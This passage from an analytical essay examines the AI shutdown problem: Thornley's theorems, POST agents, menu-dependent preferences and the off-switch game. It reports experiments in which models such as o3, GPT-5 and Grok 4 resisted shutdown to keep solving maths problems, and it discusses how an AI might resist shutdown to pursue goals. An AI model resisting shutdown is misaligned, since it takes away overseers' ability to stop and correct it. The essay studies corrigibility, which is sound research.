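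Menu-Independence rules out an agent that never takes the lowest chance of shutdown on offer but otherwise prefers lower chances, like a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Faced with chances of 10, 50 and 90 per cent, this agent takes 50 and leaves the button alone, although it would take 90 if the only alternative were 50. Thornley's last assumption rules out defending the agent by describing its outcomes more finely, so that "staying on after taking the lowest chance of shutdown" differs from "staying on". Together, the two assumptions exclude an agent that leaves the button alone to avoid taking the lowest chance of shutdown, whether we call its choices menu-dependent or say that it cares about how it came to stay on.

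Thorstad mentions that Sen and others reject Menu-Independence, but his own objection is that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His dog drops something disgusting when he asks, although it would have preferred to eat it if nobody had asked. A request can change what an agent does in two ways. First, it is evidence that something terrible may happen if the agent carries on, so the agent may come to prefer shutting down. Second, an agent that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent between obeying and ignoring them, so it violates Thornley's last assumption. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to be reliably averse to tampering with the button. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of always doing what we want and still stop when people urgently warn it of a catastrophe.

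### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley proposes training agents that have no preference about how long they run. He calls the condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and the agent may prefer one trajectory to another only if both end after the same number of steps.

Having no preference is different from being indifferent. An agent that was indifferent between a short life and a long one would prefer the long one if we improved it slightly. A POST agent would still have no preference between them, even though it prefers the improved long life to the original, so its preferences are incomplete. In practice, Thornley treats an agent as lacking a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

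Suppose an agent will collect 3 coins if people shut it down early and 10 if they do so late. By resisting, it can reduce the chance of an early shutdown from 50 to 10 per cent, but this takes time, so it collects one coin fewer either way. An agent that maximises its expected number of coins resists, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.3 is more than 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.5. With some further conditions, Thornley shows that a POST agent ignores the probabilities of early and late shutdown and compares its options separately for each. Resisting would give it 2 coins instead of 3 if it is shut down early, and 9 instead of 10 if it is shut down late, so it doesn't resist. The argument works only if the agent loses something by resisting, though it usually will.

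Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in this way by giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. In gridworlds, these agents learned to choose nearly at random among the available lengths and to collect nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

His objection is that an agent should often prefer a longer life, because it can do more good with it. If the short life offers one coin and the long life 1,000, a perfectly neutral agent still chooses the long life only half the time and averages 500.5 coins. Adding coins to the long life makes the loss as large as we like, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss. How much this matters depends on who decides when the agent stops. If people decide, the agent loses nothing by not trying to influence them. But if the agent has to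 keep itself going, by recharging its battery for example, and running flat counts as the end of a trajectory, we would have to give it some other reason to recharge.

### Three agents and a price

Suppose an agent will get b unless it pays for the menu {b, c}. Its values and the price are in the same units. We offer this choice to three agents:

- The *unsure* agent doesn't know its tastes yet. Either b is worth 10 to it and c is worth 0, or the reverse, and both are equally likely.
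- The *collector* knows that b is best and gets a bonus of 2 for every option on its menu.
- The *switcher* takes b from {b, c} but c from {b, c, d}, and cares about nothing but the item it will take.

The unsure agent values {b} at 5 and {b, c} at 10, so it will pay up to 5 for the larger set. If we tell it beforehand that b is best, it will pay nothing. If we tell it that c is best, it will pay up to 10, because {b} is now worthless to it. Learning which option is best therefore removes its willingness to pay only when that option is b, which it would have had anyway.

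| | Unsure agent | Collector | Switcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most it pays for {b, c} instead of {b} | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Most it pays after learning that b is best | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| What it takes from {b, c} | b or c, equally often | b | b |
| What it takes from {b, c, d}, if d is worthless | b or c, equally often | b | c |

We can't identify the agent from the price alone. If the unsure agent thought b was best with probability 0.8, it would value {b} at 8 and {b, c} at 10, and would pay 2, like the collector. We can tell them apart by informing them that b is best, or by watching whether they ever take c, as Ahn and Sarver suggest. The switcher pays nothing because it gets b either way, and we notice its menu dependence only when we add d. Even then, it may have learned something about c from seeing d, which we can check by telling it about c in advance.

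If outcomes are just b, c and d, only the unsure agent is consequentialist. The collector is also consequentialist if outcomes include the number of options, and so is the switcher if outcomes include enough information about the menu.

An agent that maximises empowerment behaves like the collector when it gets this offer. Having c as well as b is worth 1 bit to it, whatever we tell it about the two. The designs with a default respond to which options the agent would have if it did nothing, which none of the three agents cares about. Suppose the agent's auxiliary tasks are to get b and to get c. If doing nothing leaves it with {b}, the future-task agent with a default gives up nothing to get c, and attainable utility preservation gives the agent a reason to give something up to avoid having c. If doing nothing leaves it with {b, c}, both give something up to keep c.

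The unsure agent resembles a proposal for making AI systems accept shutdown. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), an AI is unsure what a person wants and lets the person switch it off, because the person's decision is evidence of what they want. *Corrigibility Transformation (2025)* points out that this works only if the AI is already trying to satisfy the person's preferences, which is itself a hard problem. Once the AI is sure that carrying on (b) is best, it will give up nothing to keep shutdown (c) available. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. According to Byrnes, the AI might even resist shutdown to learn what people want, and then bring that about without asking them again.

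### Shutdown experiments on language models

Experiments on shutdown come closest to testing language models in this way. In the most comprehensive one that Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, they told the model that the next use of the command would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

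The researchers then varied what they told the models:

| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown requests | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if this interferes with the current task | – | – | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

(The dashes mark figures that Thorstad doesn't give.) In a follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the researchers explained that the models should shut down by continuing to request the next task. They also stopped when they learned that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them.

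Telling a model what to do about shutdown is a little like telling the unsure agent which option is best. An agent that valued staying on for its own sake, as the collector values options, would have no reason to stop resisting when the instructions changed, unless it valued obedience more. The results therefore suggest that most of the resistance came from how the models understood their task. Grok 4's behavior is harder to interpret because it resisted most of the time until the instruction was extremely emphatic. Thorstad adds that this was one study of one task, in which no model could have done serious harm by continuing.

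These experiments vary the instructions but not the options, and they don't measure what a model would give up to stay on. They therefore can't detect a switcher, and they can tell a collector from an agent that is just finishing its task only if the collector is willing to disobey.

*ShutdownMod (2026)*, on which Thornley also worked, offers a more general method, which inserts a shutdown request into recordings of AI agents at work. The request carries a signature that the agent can verify, so refusal can't be mere caution about a forged message. The paper also examines the reasons agents give for refusing and how easily they can tell that they are being tested.

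An experimenter could adapt the method to menus by restarting an agent many times from the same point in a recorded run. In some runs, the experimenter would offer the agent an extra tool in exchange for a few steps. In others, they would first tell it that the tool is useless for the task, or add a third tool. Unlike a person choosing from menus, the agent wouldn't remember its earlier choices, so they couldn't influence later ones. But if it recognised the offer as a test, it might choose differently than it would during ordinary tasks.
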